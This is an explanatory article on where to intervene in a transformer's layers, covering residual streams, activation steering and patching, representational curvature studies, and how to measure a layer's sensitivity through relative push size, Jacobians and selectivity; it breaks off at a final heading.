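# Are the middle layers of a neural network the easiest to reshape, and where should one intervene?

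## Layers, activations and what it means to reshape a representation

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, and the last set becomes the output. Researchers can change what a trained network does by altering its weights, the parameters set during training, or by altering the numbers that pass between layers while the network runs. Either way they have to pick a layer, and many pick one near the middle because they think the network's internal representations are easiest to reshape there. Most of the evidence for and against that view comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

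### One token's path through a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the". The model looks up a stored vector, called an embedding, for the final "the". *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model called Gaperon, in which this vector holds 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Before the first layer, the vector carries little beyond the token's identity, so the two occurrences of "the" have almost the same vector.

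The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer never overwrites it. Each layer makes two additions, one from an attention block and one from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions, which is how "poured" and "tea" come to affect the vector at the last "the". The MLP block works on each position separately and computes new features from what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two steps, leaving out some rescaling, as

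$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The vector $h_\ell$ at one position is that token's activation at layer $\ell$. (In an image model, a patch of the image takes the place of the token.) After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Only the activation at the last position determines the next token, because only that position has access to the whole text.

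This additive structure governs what happens to any change made along the way. Say someone adds a vector $\delta$ to the activation at layer $\ell$. Later layers only add, so $\delta$ is still in the sum at the end:

$$\tilde h_L = h_L + \delta + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \Delta_k,$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the difference that the perturbation makes to the output of layer $k$. After the final layer the sum is empty and $\delta$ goes straight into the unembedding. After layer 5 of 32, there are 27 layers left that can amplify the change, turn it in another direction or cancel it, and attention can also carry it to later tokens. Cancellation is a real possibility: Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove stored information by adding its negative. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports clearer results from intervening at layer 33 of an 80-layer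 Llama model than at layer 50, and suggests that the earlier layer leaves more computation to process and correct the disturbance. The researchers chose layer 33 after seeing which layer gave better results, though, and they offer the explanation only as a hypothesis.

### Where the middle begins and ends

To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers use relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 33 of an 80-layer model has a relative depth of 0.41, while a 32-layer model has no layer 33. Early layers are near the embedding, where activations still mostly reflect the surface form of the text. Late layers are near the unembedding, where activations increasingly reflect the token the model is about to output. The middle layers are those in between, and the range counted as middle varies widely between papers.

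Some papers define the middle layers by convention. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) divides a 32-layer model into thirds. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) counts relative depths from 0.35 to 0.70 as middle, while *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) includes every layer except the first and the last.

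Other studies define the middle layers by measurement. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a map at each layer to predict the next token from that layer's activation, then measured how similar the map's dominant directions were in neighbouring layers. This similarity rose, stayed nearly level, then fell. Averaged over eight models, the three phases took up 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, looked for layers whose activations hold abstract, lasting content that the model could put into words, and found them between about 38% and 92% of the depth.

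Layer 28 of a 32-layer model, at relative depth 0.88, is therefore late if the model is divided into thirds, and also by the atlas's definition and the average boundary of Lombardo and colleagues, but it falls inside the middle band of the Claude study. Because these definitions differ, two papers can both report an effect "in the middle layers" while referring to entirely different layers.

Relative depth is also an imperfect way to compare models, because the same value can mean a different kind of processing in a deeper model. Lombardo and colleagues found that as models get deeper, the opening and closing phases take up a nearly fixed number of layers, and the middle phase absorbs most of the extra ones. If the closing phase takes six layers, it begins at relative depth 0.75 in a 24-layer model and at 0.91 in a 64-layer model. If a layer works well in a small model, the layer at the same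 relative depth in a large model may not.

### Shape, in two dimensions

If a layer holds only two numbers per token, each activation is a point on a plane, and a few hundred tokens make a cloud of points. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021), a paper about brains, defines the geometry of a representation by the distances between all pairs of points. Sliding or rotating the whole cloud leaves these distances unchanged. Stretching it sideways turns a circle into an ellipse and changes the geometry, because points that differ horizontally move apart while points that differ only in height do not. Uniform enlargement is a borderline case because it changes the distances but not their proportions. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (2026) treats two clouds that differ only in size as having the same shape.

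The order of the points matters as well as the distance between them. Connecting the points in token order gives a path. Three tokens at (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0) form a straight path, but moving the third to (1,1) creates a right-angled turn. Contextual curvature is the average of these turning angles over the recent context. The same definitions apply to real activations, which have thousands of dimensions, but a random push in 4,096 dimensions lies almost entirely outside the plane in which the path is turning.

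Changing a network's geometry is different from changing its behaviour. Adding the same vector to every token's activation at a layer moves the activations without changing the shape they form there. The output may still change a great deal, because the later layers receive different input while their weights stay the same. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream does not affect the model's behaviour if one also rotates every matrix that interacts with it. If one rotates only the activations, the later layers receive input their weights do not fit. So when a uniform shift at a layer changes the output, the result is evidence about how the later layers respond, and only indirectly about how easily the shape at that layer can change.

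The shape that activations form affects which changes to an activation work. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a small model trained to predict the next image of a simulated car in a valley. The activations for different car positions lay along a curve. Moving an activation along the curve moved the car in the predicted image smoothly over the hill. Moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve took it through empty regions, where the image became garbled, and sometimes across another part of the curve, which made the car jump. The model is a toy chosen to make this effect easy to see, but curved arrangements also occur in language models, where the months of the year form a loop.

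### Adding, replacing and training

Researchers intervene at a layer in three main ways. The simplest is to add a vector $v$ to the layer's activations while the model runs, $h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A vector used to change behaviour in an intended way is called a steering vector. A common way to build one for truthfulness is to average the activations for true statements and subtract the average for similar false ones. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds a vector at the last token of the prompt, after a chosen layer, and measures how far the model's answer moves. Vectors can also be added at several layers. *PIVOT* (2026), which steers a tutoring model, adds them at every other layer from 6 to 28.

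In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, saves an activation from one run and inserts it at the same place in the other. If the output shifts towards that of the first run, the activation carried something that caused the two outputs to differ. The researcher does not choose the size of the change, which equals the difference between the two activations. A researcher can also replace only part of an activation. In the Claude study, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport, and it was about to answer "Soccer". They removed the part of the activation along a direction for soccer and added an equal amount along a direction for rugby, and the model answered "Rugby".

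The third way is to change the representation through training. One version adds a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises some property of the activations at a chosen layer. This term directly affects only the weights up to that layer, because later weights don't affect those activations. But if the ordinary next-token loss is training the whole network at the same time, the later layers can adjust to the new geometry. The other version inserts an adapter, a small set of trainable weights, into a model whose own weights stay frozen, so the later layers can't adjust to the altered activations.

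An adapter's position can matter a great deal. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) tested one in Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its stack of layers several times. When the adapter was active only in the last of four passes, placing it at layer 6 raised the paper's main score, reach, from 2.5 to 21.6. Placing it at layer 20, beyond the model's middle range, gave a score of 2.6.

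Results from one kind of intervention do not necessarily hold for another. During training, a network can compensate for a change over thousands of steps, but when a vector is added to its activations, only the remaining layers can compensate.

### The claim and its three questions

King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) explicitly claim that the middle layers are the easiest to reshape in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. They trained small language models with a penalty on curvature and found that the penalty raised the error on held-out text when they applied it outside layers 7 and 8 of 12 (relative depths of 0.58 and 0.67). They took this to suggest that geometry in the middle layers is "most amenable to being reshaped without disrupting the model's predictive capacity". In the same paper, they added vectors at layer 21 of 48 in one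 model (0.44) and layer 11 of 32 in another (0.34), so the paper's "middle" layers span about a third of a network's depth.

The broader idea that the middle is where to intervene contains three separate questions.

Sensitivity is how much the output responds to a change at a given layer. Whether it is highest in the middle layers depends on how one matches the size of the change across layers, because a vector of length 5 is a large change to an activation of length 20 but a small one to an activation of length 200.

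In one sense, the middle layers are the easiest to reshape if a given change to their geometry does the least damage to the model's predictive accuracy and to abilities that nobody meant to touch. High sensitivity may count against a layer in this sense, because if every small push disturbs the output, reshaping the layer will do a lot of damage. The middle layers could be both the most responsive and the easiest to reshape only if they responded strongly along a few directions and weakly along most others.

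The best layer to intervene on depends on the purpose, and an informative layer is not necessarily the best one to change. In *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*, a detector that used the middle third of the layers scored 75.6 on reasoning tests, against 63.7 for the early third and 69.5 for the late third, but this result concerns reading a model rather than changing it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared the two directly in models that handle several media. In one model, a steering vector for emotion had no more effect than a random direction when applied at the layer where a classifier could best detect the emotion. Vectors spread over several middle-to-late layers had about 26 times the effect, although that comparison changes the number of layers as well as their depth. In *PIVOT*, the tutoring vectors had more effect in layers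 closer to the input. Removing those at layers 6 to 12 weakened six of the seven tutoring behaviours, while removing those at layers 22 to 28 weakened none.

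## The experiment behind the claim: changing curvature in the middle layers

King and colleagues wanted to know whether the path that activations trace from token to token affects a language model's uncertainty about the next token. They were not looking for the best layer to intervene on. Their remark that the middle layers are the easiest to reshape comes from the methods section, where it helps explain why they chose two particular layers for a training experiment.

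### Temporal straightening

The pixels in a video change from frame to frame in ways that are hard to predict. In 2019 Olivier Hénaff and colleagues proposed that the visual system makes prediction easier by turning the frames into internal states that lie along a straighter path, so that continuing the line gives a fair guess at the next state. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023) tested this idea, called temporal straightening, on language models in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, with tokens in place of frames.

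The researchers ran 8,408 sentences through GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, and averaged the turning angles in each sentence at every layer. The average fell from the early layers to the middle. After the middle layers, it stayed low for some sentences and rose again for others. An untrained copy of the model showed no drop, so the architecture alone does not produce it. Larger GPT-2 models straightened the sentences' paths more than smaller ones did. The researchers also trained 12-layer models on different amounts of text. Training on a million tokens produced hardly any straightening, and the effect grew up to 100 million tokens and then levelled off. They also gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of a sentence and let it write the next seven. Its continuations followed straighter paths than the human ones, and the difference was largest around layer 20.

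Other systems show similar effects. *The human language processing system straightens natural speech* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that curvature fell by about 40 degrees across the layers of WavLM, a speech model, but not in an untrained copy. *Priors in Time* (2025) reports smooth paths in the part of a language model's activations that is predictable from context.

### How to measure a bend

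Fix one layer, and let $h_k$ be the activation of token $k$ there. The step from one token to the next, and the angle between two neighbouring steps, are

$$v_k = h_{k+1} - h_k, \qquad c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\|v_{k+1}\|\,\|v_k\|}\right).$$

A path that takes the step (1,0) and then the step (1,1) turns 45 degrees, because the steps have a dot product of 1 and lengths of 1 and 1.41, which gives a cosine of 0.71. If the second step is (1,0.5) instead, the cosine is 0.89 and the path turns about 27 degrees. The angle depends only on the directions of the steps, so doubling the length of either one doesn't change it.

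King and colleagues define the contextual curvature of a token as the mean of the three latest angles,

$$C_k = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(c_{k-4} + c_{k-3} + c_{k-2}),$$

which takes in five activations and ends with the token's own. They settled on three angles because longer windows did not improve their predictions.

Real paths bend far more than these small examples. Hosseini and Fedorenko's plots for GPT-2 XL show sentence averages between roughly 100 and 130 degrees, at layer 20 as well as at layer 1. An angle above 90 degrees means that each step partly undoes the one before. Xu and colleagues supply the baseline needed to read such numbers. They consider a simple random process in which each state equals $\phi$ times the previous state plus noise, and they show that the average angle is

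$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{\phi - 1}{2}\right).$$

With $\phi = 0$, successive points are independent, and the average turn is 120 degrees rather than 90 because neighbouring steps share a point, so an unusual point sends the path out and then back. With $\phi = 1$, the process is a random walk and the average turn is 90 degrees. A path can therefore go from 120 degrees down to 90 just because the activations change more slowly, with no tendency to keep moving in one direction. Most of what Hosseini and Fedorenko call straightening falls within this range. They acknowledge that next-token prediction may reward slowly changing context and that straighter paths may be a by-product.

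If a path usually turns by more than 90 degrees, extrapolating by repeating the last step gives a larger error than assuming that the activation will not move. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, also reaches a sceptical conclusion, from different evidence. He fitted a line through the activations of three consecutive words in the 12-layer GPT-2 and compared its direction with the steps that followed. At layer 6 the absolute cosine was 0.44 for the next step and 0.10 for the step after that. At the final layer it was still 0.54 three words further on. Barenholtz infers that the model computes each state afresh from the whole context and does not use the path for its own processing.

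Even the 0.44 is weak evidence of momentum. The fitted line and the next step share a point, so unrelated activations would score about 0.5 on this measure, with the step pointing backwards along the line. A model could still extrapolate within a few dimensions that a measure over the whole activation misses. Even without extrapolation, curvature could carry information about a model's uncertainty, and King and colleagues' experiments bear on this weaker claim.

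### Curvature and uncertainty

They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which is zero when one token has all the probability and 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely. They computed it for passages from LAMBADA, a set of narratives whose last word people can guess only after reading the whole passage. They compared this entropy with contextual curvature at every layer of GPT-2 XL and of Pythia-2.8B, a 32-layer model.

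In GPT-2 XL, curvature was lowest around layer 23 (relative depth 0.48), and it predicted entropy best near the same layer. Pythia showed the same pattern. The correlation was weak, peaking at about 0.15, so curvature accounts for about 2% of the variation in entropy. At the straightest layers, curvature still predicted entropy better than the length of the activations or the distance between them did. In checkpoints from Pythia's training, curvature dropped sharply in the early and middle layers around 0.7% of the way through a run of 300 billion tokens, and its correlation with entropy rose at the same point.

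Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, varied the text given to a model without changing its weights. They used Gemma-2-27B, which has 46 layers and straightens the path of its representations of ordinary prose most at layers 15 to 25 (0.33 to 0.54 of the network's depth). Shuffling the words greatly reduced this effect. In their main test, they placed 36 common words on a hidden six-by-six grid and showed the model a random walk over it as a plain list of words, followed by a new five-word walk. After a long context, the model gave higher scores to words that were neighbours on the grid, and the path through the test walk was straighter in the middle layers by three quarters of a standard deviation. The straightening also appeared in a harder version with a hidden layer of categories, for transitions that the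 researchers had withheld from the context. Across five context lengths, average straightening correlated at 0.87 with the gap in scores between neighbours and non-neighbours, but almost any two measures that rise with context length would correlate strongly across five averages.

The pattern did not hold when the task was to apply a rule. Hosseini and colleagues gave the model a series of countries, each followed by its capital. Each further example straightened the path through the fixed formatting between question and answer, but the path through the answer itself did not change, even though they analysed only the cases that the model got right. In a set of riddles, eight worked examples made the answer's path less straight by one standard deviation. Curvature in the middle layers is thus a sign of one kind of prediction, the continuation of a familiar sequence, and there is little reason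 to straighten the paths in order to improve a model's answers to questions.

One supplementary plot also shows that the layers where the path is straightest are not the ones where the grid's layout is clearest. Hosseini and colleagues compared layers 2, 22 and 44 in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Longer context rearranged the activations at layers 22 and 44 but not at layer 2, and the grid's layout was clearest at layer 44. They made no interventions, so their results cannot show what would happen if someone bent or straightened the path.

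### Five ways to push an activation

King and colleagues made that intervention by adding a vector $\delta$ to one token's activation, at layer 21 of GPT-2 XL or layer 11 of Pythia. They recorded the changes in contextual curvature, $\Delta C$, and next-token entropy, $\Delta H$. The length of $\delta$ was always 0.2 times the distance from that token's activation to the next token's.

This push is small. Suppose the last two steps are again (1,0) and (1,1), and the following step is as long as the second. Then $\delta$ has length 0.28. Moving the last point straight down by that amount changes the second step to (1,0.72) and reduces the bend from 45 degrees to about 36. A push of this relative size can turn the step by at most 11.5 degrees. Only one of the three angles in $C_k$ involves the altered step, so contextual curvature changes by less than 4 degrees.

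For each token, they drew 300 such pushes and calculated the correlation between $\Delta C$ and $\Delta H$, then averaged the correlations over tokens. They repeated this for five families of perturbation that differ only in their allowed directions.

| Perturbation | Directions allowed | Did entropy follow curvature? |
|---|---|---|
| Full space | Any | Not reliably |
| Random subspace | A randomly chosen plane | Not reliably |
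| Activation subspace | The two directions in which the layer's activations vary most | Not reliably |
| Trajectory subspace | The two main directions of that text's own steps | Yes |
| Planar subspace | The plane of the two latest steps | Yes, most strongly |

Pushes in the plane of the path change curvature more than random pushes do, which could distort the comparison. King and colleagues therefore weighted the samples so that all five families had a similar spread of curvature changes, but they capped the weights, so the match may be incomplete. Using subspaces with 5 or 10 dimensions instead of the two-dimensional plane gave similar results.

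In both models, pushes along the path raised entropy on average when they sharpened the angle. This is informative because there is no obvious reason why sharpening a particular angle should raise entropy when an activation moves within an arbitrary plane. But the result does not isolate curvature as the cause. The steps between activations also reflect what the latest tokens contributed, so a push along them changes content as well as the shape of the path.

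The three null results tell us less than they seem to. For a small push, entropy changes by roughly $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is the direction in which entropy rises fastest, and the latest angle changes by roughly $n\cdot\delta$, where $n$ always lies in the plane of the last two steps. Over random pushes in the whole space, the correlation between the two changes is the cosine of the angle between $g$ and $n$. Over pushes within the plane, only the part of $g$ in that plane counts, so

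$$\frac{r_{\text{full}}}{r_{\text{planar}}} \approx \frac{\|g_{\text{plane}}\|}{\|g\|}.$$

GPT-2 XL's activations have 1,600 dimensions. If entropy is no more sensitive in the plane of the path than in any other, the ratio is about $\sqrt{2/1600}$, or 0.035, and a planar correlation of 0.5 would shrink to less than 0.02 in the full space. King and colleagues take the null results to suggest that the model's predictions are robust to curvature changes off the path. But the correlation would also be weak if random pushes changed entropy a good deal for reasons unrelated to curvature. None of the five correlations measures how much entropy changed, since a correlation of 0.5 could come from changes of a thousandth of a bit or of a whole bit.

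### The same pushes in early and late layers

The paper's appendix has the comparison most relevant to choosing a layer. King and colleagues repeated the perturbations at early and late layers. The effects were negligible in early layers. In Pythia's late layers the relationship reversed, and perturbations along the path that increased curvature went with lower entropy.

To find out why, they compared how Pythia ranked the possible next tokens before and after each push. Entropy alone can't reveal a change in this ranking. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.49 bits. If a push changes these to 0.4, 0.33 and 0.27, entropy rises to 1.57 bits but the ranking stays the same. If the push instead reverses them to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the third token becomes the most likely, but entropy is still 1.49 bits.

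All five kinds of push largely preserved the ranking in Pythia's middle layers, but pushes along the path reordered much of it in the late layers. King and colleagues conclude that the late pushes disrupted the output in general and that the negative correlation there has no clear geometric meaning.

Pushes in the middle layers were selective, shifting the entropy while preserving the order of the candidates. But in this experiment, pushes along the path disturbed the output most in the late layers, where the fewest layers remain to absorb or rework them. Pushes in the early layers also preserved the ranking, but they had almost no effect. The evidence on ranking comes from one model and depends on scaling each push to the local step, which is only one way to match push sizes across layers.

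### Training a straighter model

For the last experiment King and colleagues trained small models from scratch, using the 12-layer GPT-2 design and 100 million tokens from books and Wikipedia. To the usual next-token loss they added a penalty at layers 7 and 8,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{curv}} = \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_k c_k,$$

where $n$ is the number of angles in the sequence and $\lambda$ rose gradually from 0 to 0.01. The penalty rewards straighter paths, and the resulting models are the "untangled" ones. Reversing its sign rewards bends and gives "tangled" models. They trained three models of each kind and three without any penalty, from different random starting weights. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) applies a curvature penalty to visual world models, which predict the results of actions, in order to make planning easier.

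As intended, the penalty lowered middle-layer curvature in the untangled models and raised it in the tangled ones. The loss on held-out text was similar for all three groups. The untangled models had slightly lower entropy on all three test datasets, and the tangled models had higher entropy on two of the three.

Entropy can change while the loss stays the same because the loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next. If that token gets a probability of 0.5, the loss is 1 bit however the other half is distributed. The entropy is 1 bit if the other half goes to a single token and 2.5 bits if it is divided equally among eight tokens. A model with lower entropy is more confident, but King and colleagues leave open whether its confidence is better justified.

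The small entropy effect is hard to generalise for two reasons. The comparison includes only sentences whose curvature moved the intended way in both the tangled and the untangled models, so it does not describe the average sentence. The penalty was also mild. If the code measures angles in radians, as is usual, the penalty cannot exceed about 0.03 per layer, which is far smaller than the next-token loss of a small language model. The unchanged validation loss therefore does not show how much the middle layers can be reshaped before the loss rises.

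### The sentence about other layers

King and colleagues base their claim about the middle layers on the higher validation loss they found when they penalised curvature elsewhere. They report this finding in a single sentence, without saying which layers they tried, how many runs they did at each, or how much the loss increased. Their wording would fit a rise of either 0.1% or 10%.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the other layers, because the same $\lambda$ need not change curvature by the same amount everywhere. If a penalty straightened the path by 20 degrees at layer 2 and by 5 degrees at layer 7, the greater damage at layer 2 would be weak evidence about which layer is more flexible. King and colleagues also chose layers 7 and 8 partly because paths are typically straightest there, so the untangling penalty reinforced what ordinary training already does at that depth. The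 tangled models are better evidence for the claim, since their penalty pushed against that tendency and their validation loss hardly changed either.

Even a careful comparison would cover only one property of the geometry, in one small architecture, during training from scratch. The layers after layer 8 were learning at the same time, so they could adapt to the new paths. A penalty closer to the output leaves fewer layers to adapt. The result also doesn't extend to every way of straightening. In *Semantic Tube Prediction*, Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) applied a related penalty to the last layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model while fine-tuning it to write regular expressions. The average cosine between successive stretches of the path rose from about −0.4 to 0.4, a far larger change of direction than any in King and colleagues' perturbations. The next-token loss stayed about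 the same.

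## How to measure a layer's sensitivity

King and colleagues scaled each added vector to the distance between neighbouring activations. They might have ranked the layers differently if they had used vectors of equal length at every layer. There is no standard way to choose the length, and "sensitivity" itself has several meanings. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) corrupts the input text with typos and similar errors, then measures how much the direction of each layer's averaged activation changes. *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (2026) masks the activations of the context tokens after a given layer, measures the change in the output probabilities, and compares it with the change at the neighbouring layer. Neither procedure adds a vector to an activation, so neither shows which layer responds most to an added vector.

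### Absolute and relative size

Let $D$ be the change in the output when someone adds a vector $\delta$ to the activation $h_\ell$. A common choice for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the next-token probabilities before and after the push. One can divide $D$ by the length of the added vector or by its relative size:

$$S_{\text{len}} = \frac{D}{\|\delta\|}, \qquad S_{\text{rel}} = \frac{D}{\|\delta\|/\|h_\ell\|} = \|h_\ell\|\, S_{\text{len}}.$$

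The relative measure is the absolute one multiplied by the length of the activation. If activations get longer with depth, it favours later layers. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of activation | 20 | 60 | 300 |
| Length of added vector | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Relative size | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Output change | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
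| Change per unit of length | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| Change per unit of relative size | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The middle layer is the most sensitive per unit of length and the late layer per unit of relative size, and both rankings are correct.

Dividing afterwards is still a poor substitute for giving both layers pushes of the same relative size. The vector at the late layer would need a length of 60 to match the middle layer's relative size of 0.20. If the output change grew in proportion to the vector's length, the late layer's change would then be 1.5 times the middle layer's. But KL divergence grows with the square of the length for small pushes, and if that held here, the late layer's change would be 7.5 times the middle layer's. Finding the actual change requires adding the longer vector and measuring the result.

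### Why activations get longer with depth

When a layer adds an update $u$ to the residual stream, the new squared length is

$$\|h+u\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + \|u\|^2 + 2\,h\cdot u.$$

An update makes the activation longer, even when it is at right angles to it, unless it points far enough backwards. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that in a space with thousands of dimensions, successive updates are unlikely to point that far backwards consistently. In their experiments, activations in standard models grew up to 120 times as long as those in a version designed to control the growth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) calls the growth well known in pre-norm transformers, the common design in which each block rescales its input to a standard length, and lists several attempts to contain it.

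In GPT-2 XL, activations get about 4.5% longer with each layer through most of the network, so they are nearly five times as long at layer 41 as at layer 5. In some Pythia and GPT-Neo models, however, activations get shorter again in the last layers.

The rescaling is a practical reason to measure a push relative to the activation's length. A block in a pre-norm model receives the activation at a standard length, so it responds almost entirely to the activation's direction. A vector of length 12, added at right angles, turns an activation of length 20 by 31 degrees, one of length 60 by 11 degrees, and one of length 300 by just over 2 degrees. Pushes of equal relative size, added at the same angle to the activation, turn it equally at every layer, so they allow a fairer comparison of how the later layers respond to a changed direction.

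Researchers usually divide by the layer's average activation length, which works well if the lengths at that layer are similar. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) checked seven models and found that the lengths vary little, with a standard deviation as low as 2.5% of the mean. The first token is a common exception. In GPT-2 XL, its activation is far longer than the rest through most of the network, so including it would inflate the average.

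Dividing by length can also mislead if all the activations at a layer share a large constant part. Suppose the activations have length 100 and the shared part has length 95. The remainder, which distinguishes one token from another, has length 31, because the two parts are at right angles and their squared lengths must add up to 10,000. A push of length 10 is then 10% of the activation but 32% of the part that varies. Dividing by the typical distance between activations avoids this problem. So does dividing by the distance to the next activation, which is what King and colleagues do. Either method can produce a different ranking from dividing by length.

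### The Jacobian from a layer to the output

For very small pushes, calculus gives the response to every direction at once. Let $z$ be the logits, the scores that the model assigns to the tokens before the softmax. The Jacobian of layer $\ell$ is the matrix of derivatives

$$J_\ell = \frac{\partial z}{\partial h_\ell}, \qquad \Delta z \approx J_\ell\,\delta.$$

Each entry of the matrix gives the rate at which one token's score changes with one coordinate of the activation. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies the same approximation to a model's last activation, with probabilities in place of logits. It bounds the output change by the Frobenius norm of the matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) times the length of the push. A typical push changes the output far less than this. In 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square change for a push in a random direction is 1/64 of the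 bound.

A single number per layer therefore can't show how sensitivity varies with direction. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular input directions. Suppose two layers have 4,096 dimensions each. At the first, one singular value is 10 and the rest are 0.1. At the second, they are all 1. A random push of unit length changes the logits by about 0.19 at the first layer and by 1 at the second, so the first is about five times less sensitive to a random push. But a unit push along the strongest direction changes the logits by 10 at the first layer and by 1 at the second, which makes the first ten times more sensitive to the best-chosen push.

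Real models resemble the first layer in this example. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. They multiplied these together to track how a small change at a given layer affects the final activation, then calculated the product's effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that dominate the response. From the first of Llama's 32 layers, the effective rank was 6.7 out of 4,096 dimensions. For the last layer alone, it was about 436. A random vector has only about 4% of its length within any given seven-dimensional subspace, so a random push at the first layer mostly misses the dominant directions. Training produces much of this narrowing. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank from the first layer was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards. However, a layer with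 a low effective rank can still respond strongly overall, because effective rank only measures how evenly the response is spread across directions.

Another result in the same paper seems to favour the middle layers. It concerns the condition number of a single layer's Jacobian, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest and equals 1 if the layer stretches all directions equally. In Llama, this number was about a million in the first five layers, between 100 and 1,000 in layers 5 to 19, and between 100,000 and a million after that. The middle layers therefore distort small changes least. But each figure describes only one layer, and a change made at layer 12 must still pass through all the later layers to reach the output.

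Profiles of single layers also differ between models. *No Free Swap* (2026) estimated the largest singular value of each block's Jacobian in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M, which each have 24 layers. In GPT-2 Medium, this value fell from about 18 at the start to 0.75 at layer 20, where Pythia's was still 4.51.

The number of layers left introduces one more choice. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, describe the growth of a perturbation by a rate per layer,

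$$\chi = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{\|\delta_{\text{final}}\|}{\|\delta\|},$$

where $T$ is the number of layers between the push and the output. If a push grows eightfold over 24 layers, its rate is 0.087. If another doubles over 4 layers, its rate is 0.173. The first has the larger total effect and the second grows faster, so a comparison by rate removes the advantage that early layers get from having more computation ahead of them.

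All these Jacobians hold only near one activation on one input, which tempts researchers to average over many inputs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages the Jacobian to the final activation over 1,000 prompts and over token positions, in order to find directions that make the model likely to say a particular word. For that purpose averaging helps, because it removes effects that are specific to one context. As a measure of sensitivity it can fail badly. If a push moves the final activation by +5 along some direction on half the prompts and by −5 on the other half, the average response is zero even though the model responds strongly every time. Ostrow and colleagues make the loss explicit. For a unit direction $v$, the averaged Jacobian $\bar J$ gives

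$$\|\bar J v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the response. The factors $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$ lie between 0 and 1 and fall when the response varies across later tokens or between contexts. To measure sensitivity, one should average the sizes of the responses, which gives $a$, rather than the matrices themselves.

### Selectivity

A strong response may be unwelcome if much of it has nothing to do with the purpose of the intervention. Selectivity compares the two parts:

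$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{intended effect}}{\text{unintended change}}.$$

The intended effect might be the rise in the log-odds of a polite reply, and the unintended change the KL divergence on unrelated prompts. Their ratio, the selectivity, depends on the strength of the push. For small pushes, log-odds change roughly in proportion to the vector's length and KL divergence with its square, so halving the vector roughly doubles the selectivity. A fair comparison between layers therefore requires adjusting the strength at each one until the intended effects are equal. Suppose a vector produces an intended effect of 0.8 and an unintended change of 0.4 at layer A, a selectivity of 2. At layer B the same vector produces 0.2 and 0.02, a selectivity of 10. Matching layer A's intended effect at layer B takes a vector four times as long, which raises the unintended change sixteenfold to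 0.32 and lowers layer B's selectivity to 2.5.

### Small pushes and large ones

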